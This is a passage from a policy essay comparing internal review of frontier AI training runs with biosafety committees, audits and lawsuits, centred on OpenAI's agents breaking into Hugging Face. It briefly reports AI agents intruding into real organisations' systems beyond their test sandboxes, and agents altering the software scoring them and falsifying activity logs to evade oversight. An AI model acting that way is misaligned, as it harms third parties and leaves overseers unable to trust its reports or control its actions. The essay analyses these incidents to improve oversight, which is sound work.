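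OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also lead other employees to decide that it is safer to say nothing, whatever the reason for it. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

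None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could address this without giving up control by agreeing to answer each serious finding in writing before the next large run starts, as OpenAI's training teams are already supposed to answer an internal dissent.

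### Internal audit

An internal audit unit checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. An internal review body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a particular model, while an auditor would ask whether the group received accurate reports and met when it should have, and whether anyone acted on its advice.

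Gomez and colleagues set out what such a unit could examine at a frontier developer.

| Level | What auditors test | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards block harmful output | Quickly | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately | Medium |
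| Governance | Who can approve, stop or override a decision, and whether warnings reach them | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside checks mostly covered specific claims about models, and found little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company. This is unfortunate because governance audits are the cheapest of the three and would have been most relevant to the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. Auditors could have staged an alert months earlier and timed how long it took to reach someone willing to stop a test.

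Staffing involves a trade-off between secrecy and independence. Employees can see sensitive code with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent, though each outsider with access adds a security risk. The paper argues that a chief audit executive inside the company should bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. The company could limit the risk further by letting them read sensitive material only in a secure room or for a fixed time.

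Annual audits are usual elsewhere but may be too infrequent here. The paper cites an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so more than three could come out between audits. Auditing every model would slow the safety teams as well as the researchers. A sensible compromise might be to audit governance every year, monitoring every quarter, and a model's tests whenever a new threshold is at stake.

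The developer always pays for internal audit, and the public rarely sees the results. The audit's independence depends on the board, which approves the audit plan. If a founder dominates the company, directors may be reluctant to act on an unwelcome report. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work in which Schuett raised this problem. The six signatories of the White House accord have already promised an internal checking team and an independent board committee, which are most of what an internal audit function needs. No law requires them to create one under that name.

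### Decisions that nobody flagged

The new federal body for biology may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects need no special review. None of the AI arrangements described here includes a comparable duty. An auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer complies with its own policy, but this might or might not involve looking at runs that the company considered routine. At OpenAI, Apollo is limited to agreed claims and models, and METR's first assessment covers the largest run.

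Assessors have good reason to start with the largest training run, since it is the most likely to produce new abilities, but examining it won't show whether staff wrongly treated a smaller run as harmless. For example, an assessor who examined only OpenAI's largest run would have missed the agents that wrote files to Hugging Face in May, which were in a separate research project.

METR has broad access at Anthropic, so it could probably look at some routine decisions there. But to estimate how often the company gets them wrong, METR would need to sample at random from a full list of training runs and internal tests that includes the reason each one skipped further review. Developers don't appear to publish such a list, even in summary. An internal audit unit is well placed to ask for one because it stays at the company all year and can look at sensitive projects without preparing everything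 for publication.

### Investigations after the damage

Government investigators can demand records that a developer would not give to an outside reviewer it had invited. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and on November 16 he sued the company. The suit claims public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither legal basis was designed for AI, but the complaint directly concerns training and testing, and alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safe its testing was. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

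In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says it has made extensive and transparent efforts to fix the problem, and that California has singled it out over something "every major AI lab" has found. The Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile begun investigating the whole industry.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so the total would be about $400,000 if a court counted one violation per entity for each of the roughly 80 incidents. That is trivial for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. The state also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct and an order making OpenAI change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unlike an evaluator's report, such an order could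 bind OpenAI's training.

The lawsuit could also discourage other developers from searching carefully for old incidents. OpenAI's own searches made the lawsuit possible. The company reported the figure of 80 to the attorney general, who is now using it against the company. Mandatory reporting would only partly help, because a company can't report incidents it never looked for. An auditor with access to the logs could look for them instead.

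## What the biosafety record predicts for developers, and where the comparison fails

Developers have reviewed their own models for only a few years, while biosafety committees have fifty years of experience. If both kinds of review fail for the same reasons, the committees' record supports five predictions about developers:

1. Risky work will go unflagged when the people doing it decide whether it is risky.
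2. The quality of review will vary between developers.
3. Reviewers who depend on the company will seldom refuse.
4. Records of review will stay closed unless someone compels disclosure.
5. Reform will follow exposure by outsiders.

The predictions and the tests we propose for them are our own. In 2019, Jordan used the biosafety committee as a model for reviewing AI research, but she was designing a committee, not predicting how one would behave. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty older checks on people's decisions, from football referees to bank supervisors. The list includes the Asilomar conference but not the committees that followed it, and the paper presents its examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

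We made the predictions after seeing what happened in 2026, so the events of that year can't test them. A fair test needs evidence that nobody has collected yet.

### Unflagged work

At both biology laboratories and AI developers, the person who plans an experiment usually knows the most about it, is the first to decide whether it needs special review, and loses time if she says it does.

The prediction is weakest for the largest training runs. A virologist can start some experiments with materials already in the freezer, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a frontier run is long and expensive and takes a lot of planning. Nobody could start one unnoticed, and a company can require review of every run above a certain size without asking the team whether the run is dangerous. We therefore expect most missed cases to be smaller runs, tests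 of existing models, and changes to the tasks a model trains on.

Developers can also search for their mistakes afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three intrusions into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. A university has no comparable record of what its researchers did in the lab. But the search supports the prediction, because the tests had finished before anyone recognised the intrusions.

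Outside reviewers could test the prediction by taking a random sample of runs and tests that a developer's staff had treated as routine, mixing in some that staff had flagged, and judging them all without knowing which were which. The routine cases would have to be drawn from a complete list that included small experiments. If the reviewers found no errors among 300 routine cases, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent, and we would be wrong about that developer.

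### Differences between developers

Biosafety committees seem to reach different decisions even though they all apply the NIH Guidelines, because the rules leave room for judgment and nobody routinely compares their decisions. Developers write their own rules, so we expect their decisions to differ more.

Developers' written policies on board oversight vary widely. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers on how well their boards oversee decisions about risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent, Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine scored 10 percent or less. Chief executives at most of the 12 companies kept a lot of discretion over whether to go ahead. However, these scores rate documents, and a company with a vague policy could still have excellent reviewers.

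Developers' practices should vary less over time because there are so few developers. About a dozen companies have such policies, compared with thousands of biosafety committees. Researchers move between the companies, and METR now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the practices they come to share may not be good. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wrongly believed that their cyber tests were isolated from the outside world, and companies that learn from each other can also copy mistakes.

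One way to test the prediction would be to have several developers' review bodies assess the same safety case, with the company's name removed. The prediction would fail if bodies at different companies disagreed no more often than two separate panels from one company.

### Reviewers who seldom refuse

A reviewer whose employer can replace her has a reason to approve its plans. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined this problem at OpenAI. At the time, the company's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's policy did not protect members from removal. The board could overrule the leadership, but it relied on the group for information. OpenAI rewrote the policy in 2025, so some of these rules may have changed.

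Even a body with formal power may not be able to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but within days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The money at stake makes refusal harder at a developer than at a university. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A biosafety committee that refuses a project might cost its university a grant. Employees who own shares in a developer could also lose money themselves if a refusal delayed an important model.

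Other differences make refusal easier. OpenAI's September guidelines give each of three leaders a veto, and safety researchers with scarce skills can probably find another job more easily than a biologist who has angered the people deciding on her tenure.

A low refusal rate would not confirm the prediction, since good reviewers may fix a plan before a decision is due. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. This count is better than the refusal rate, but a company could inflate it by recording trivial changes. We would prefer to give independent reviewers the same files that the internal body saw. If the internal reviewers blocked or changed as many plans over two years as the independent ones would have, their dependence on the company did not weaken the review. The comparison should include runs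 that the company badly wanted and periods without a recent incident.

### Closed records

Publishing a record of review can embarrass the institution and help its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to other people. NIH could make universities post their minutes because it paid for their research. No funder has similar power over frontier developers, so pressure has to come from legislators, courts or customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that governments, as customers, refuse to buy from a supplier that won't say who can stop its systems and who checks those decisions.

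They also argue that the first developer to answer these questions openly should sell more, because a hospital or bank can start using a model sooner if it can show who checked it. They accept that this will happen only if customers ask. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, however, gives developers a reason to disclose less.

Developers have been more open about some failures than many universities were. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, whereas Texas A&M kept an infection from the government for over a year. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret.

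We would give up the prediction if most leading developers, without any legal duty to do so, spent two years publishing what their reviewers decided about individual runs, including objections and refusals. One company doing so would not be enough, since Boston University also posted its minutes before NIH required it to.

### Reform after exposure

A known weakness is easy to tolerate until it causes a public failure. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe even the Select Agent Program, which they think has worked fairly well, as largely a reaction to terrorist incidents. At OpenAI, staff noticed warning signs in May 2026, but most of the reforms came after the Hugging Face attack.

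Asilomar is a counterexample, because scientists paused their experiments and wrote rules before anyone was known to have been harmed. The first developer policies also came before any major incident. The prediction therefore applies to what makes institutions repair an existing review system, not what makes them create one.

Safety failures could become public much faster in AI than in biology. A laboratory infection may be visible only to the patient and a few colleagues, but an agent that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's computers. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion five days after it began. If this is typical, developers will have less time to ignore a problem than universities had.

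This prediction is hard to test because, when incidents are frequent, almost any reform will come soon after one, even if the incident did not cause it. Researchers would need internal records to see what prompted each change. We would abandon the prediction if most of the substantial improvements developers made to their review in 2027 and 2028 addressed weaknesses that their own staff had found before any outsider knew of them.

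### An experiment that changes as it runs

A model's abilities emerge during training, so its reviewers have no equivalent of a pathogen's risk group to start from. When a new or emerging biological agent lacks a risk group or recommended containment level, NIH's draft policy bars a committee from approving work with it until NIH has set one. The current Guidelines have a similar rule.

We think the most important limit on the precedent is that AI developers' reviewers decide on their own about the kind of case that a biosafety committee would have to refer to NIH. A new frontier model is more like an unclassified agent than a familiar virus. American rules do not leave decisions about unclassified agents to the local committee, but no public body does NIH's job for AI.

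Approval in advance also covers less of a training run than of a biology project. NIH's draft would let a committee approve a project for up to three years, but researchers would have to return to the committee before making any change that could affect the safety assessment. This rule works because researchers usually choose the changes. During training, the model changes with every update, without anyone choosing each change or submitting it for approval.

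*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, proposes handling this by testing the model at many points during training. The developer would estimate the model's progress in advance, and the regulator would compare the test results with the estimate. If a model matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further, the regulator could force a pause. A developer could use the same method by putting the estimate in its safety case and letting the approval lapse if the model exceeded it.

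A permit can also limit the scale of an activity. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how an American company that test-markets a new chemical may not exceed the maximum quantity or number of people exposed that it reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. A similar approval for training might limit the number of agents that can run at once. If reviewers had considered only 50 agents, the developer would have to return to them before using 1,000.

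Laboratories also have better evidence about their containment than developers do. Engineers have tested safety cabinets and air filters for decades, and a virus cannot study the equipment that contains it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a frontier model may be able to read a check and plan around it. In July, OpenAI's agents altered the software scoring them and falsified their activity logs. But a developer can attack its sandbox thousands of times and repair it after each failure, which would be too dangerous to try with live Ebola virus. These tests are most informative when the attacking model is about as capable as the one the sandbox must contain.

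Another difficulty is that developers complete few large runs. Suppose a developer has completed ten independent, equally risky runs without a serious escape. If each run had a 26 percent chance of one, the developer would still have a clean record about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten successes can't rule out a very high risk. In practice the record is even less informative, since each run may train a more capable model than the last. A biosafety committee with hundreds of similar, low-risk projects can learn much more from its own record.

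A developer can compensate by assigning many full-time experts to one run, which few biosafety committees could do. But wealthy companies don't necessarily spend much on review. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that safety and quality take 50 to 90 percent of drug development costs, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. The gap is probably smaller, because the drug figure includes trials that also test whether a drug works. The AI figure relies partly on unnamed insiders.

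### Reasons for optimism

Paul Berg, who was not a neutral judge, later called the guidelines that followed Asilomar "remarkably effective", according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Some participants, who had helped to set the standard, argued to their university leaders that their work now required new safety facilities. The episode shows that researchers can come to regard safety rules as their own, which makes them more likely to report a problem that no inspector would find.

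Internal reviewers also know things that outsiders don't. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) warns that institutional ethics committees may not know what the latest models can do. A colleague who watched the previous training run has a better idea of what might go wrong in the next. But both kinds of reviewer have drawbacks. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020) cites an argument by Friesen and colleagues that ethics boards often lack the technical expertise to review AI research, while committees funded by industry may have a conflict of interest.

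Stanford University provides some of the best evidence that review can change AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review board considers proposals to one of the university's major AI funding programmes, and researchers can't receive the money until they complete the review. In surveys and interviews reported in *ESR* (2021), 58 percent of researchers felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The people who ran the board collected these answers, and some of the researchers may have hoped for more grants, so the figures could be too favourable. Still, a board that approved everything without comment would be unlikely to get such answers.

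Together with Virginia Tech's recovery, this is good evidence that an institution can review its own researchers well, but weaker evidence that a company can do the same for its most valuable product. Stanford could withhold money from a researcher without giving up anything it badly needed, whereas a developer that stops a large run delays its income.

### How the comparison can mislead

Developers can afford more staff and closer monitoring than most biosafety committees had, so the committees' failures could make developers' internal review look more hopeless than it is. If that review fails, it will probably be for reasons other than understaffing or weak monitoring, such as pressure to launch a product or a warning that reaches the wrong person.

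The comparison can also make internal review look safer than it is. A careless biosafety committee could go years without hurting anyone, because most of the experiments were harmless. The same carelessness would do more damage if frontier training is more dangerous. Biosafety committees also worked under national rules specifying what each containment level required. A developer whose committee has no outside rules to apply has copied only part of that system.

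An internal review body for AI training runs could also copy the biosafety committee's narrow remit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that research ethics boards focus more on the direct effects on participants than on what others later do with the research. Biosafety committees have a similar limit. A review body patterned on either might make sure that a training run is well contained without asking whether the company should train the model at all.

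A RAND study compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect analogue. It treats control of physical and non-physical assets as different problems. A laboratory can destroy its stock of a virus, and a developer can delete its own copy of a model, but the developer has no reliable way to recover stolen weights.

### Other institutions that AI review could copy

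Authors who compare AI review with other institutions mostly want to make reviewers more independent or give someone outside the company a veto. Caputo would keep the reviewers inside but protect them as American law protects the leaders of the Federal Reserve. The board would confirm their appointments, managers could not freely dismiss them, and their budget would not depend on the company's growth. He thinks developers would still need outside regulation.

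Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer the model of bank supervisors, who can work inside a bank without depending on it for their pay. Under their proposal, all participating developers would pay into a fund for supervisors, who could stop a training run above an agreed size. The arrangement could start with a contract, although they admit that a company could withdraw when a stop would harm it most. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if developers adopted their ideas.

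An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, proposes an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Membership would be compulsory, and the government would have to approve the body's rules. Nearly every major American developer already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that could take on this role if Congress gave it legal authority. Such a body could make standards more consistent, but the companies would still have a large say in writing them.

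Other proposals give the decision to a public authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would start by requiring companies to notify the government of planned frontier runs. The government could later require a risk assessment, and eventually its own approval, as it does for some high-risk biological experiments. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests an international organisation that would approve high-risk AI research in advance, because self-regulation risks conflicts of interest. The paper compares this to the ethics boards that review biomedical research, which is slightly odd because universities and hospitals often appoint those boards themselves.

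Canada's system for pathogens seems to us a better model than the American biosafety committee. As Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe it, anyone doing potentially dangerous pathogen research needs a government licence, whoever pays for it. Applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them, and the rules cover newly engineered pathogens as well as a list of known ones. A similar licence for AI would cover private companies and models whose abilities nobody has yet measured. The main obstacle may be staffing, because governments have struggled to hire AI experts. Officials who could not judge a safety case would have to rely on the developer's reviewers.
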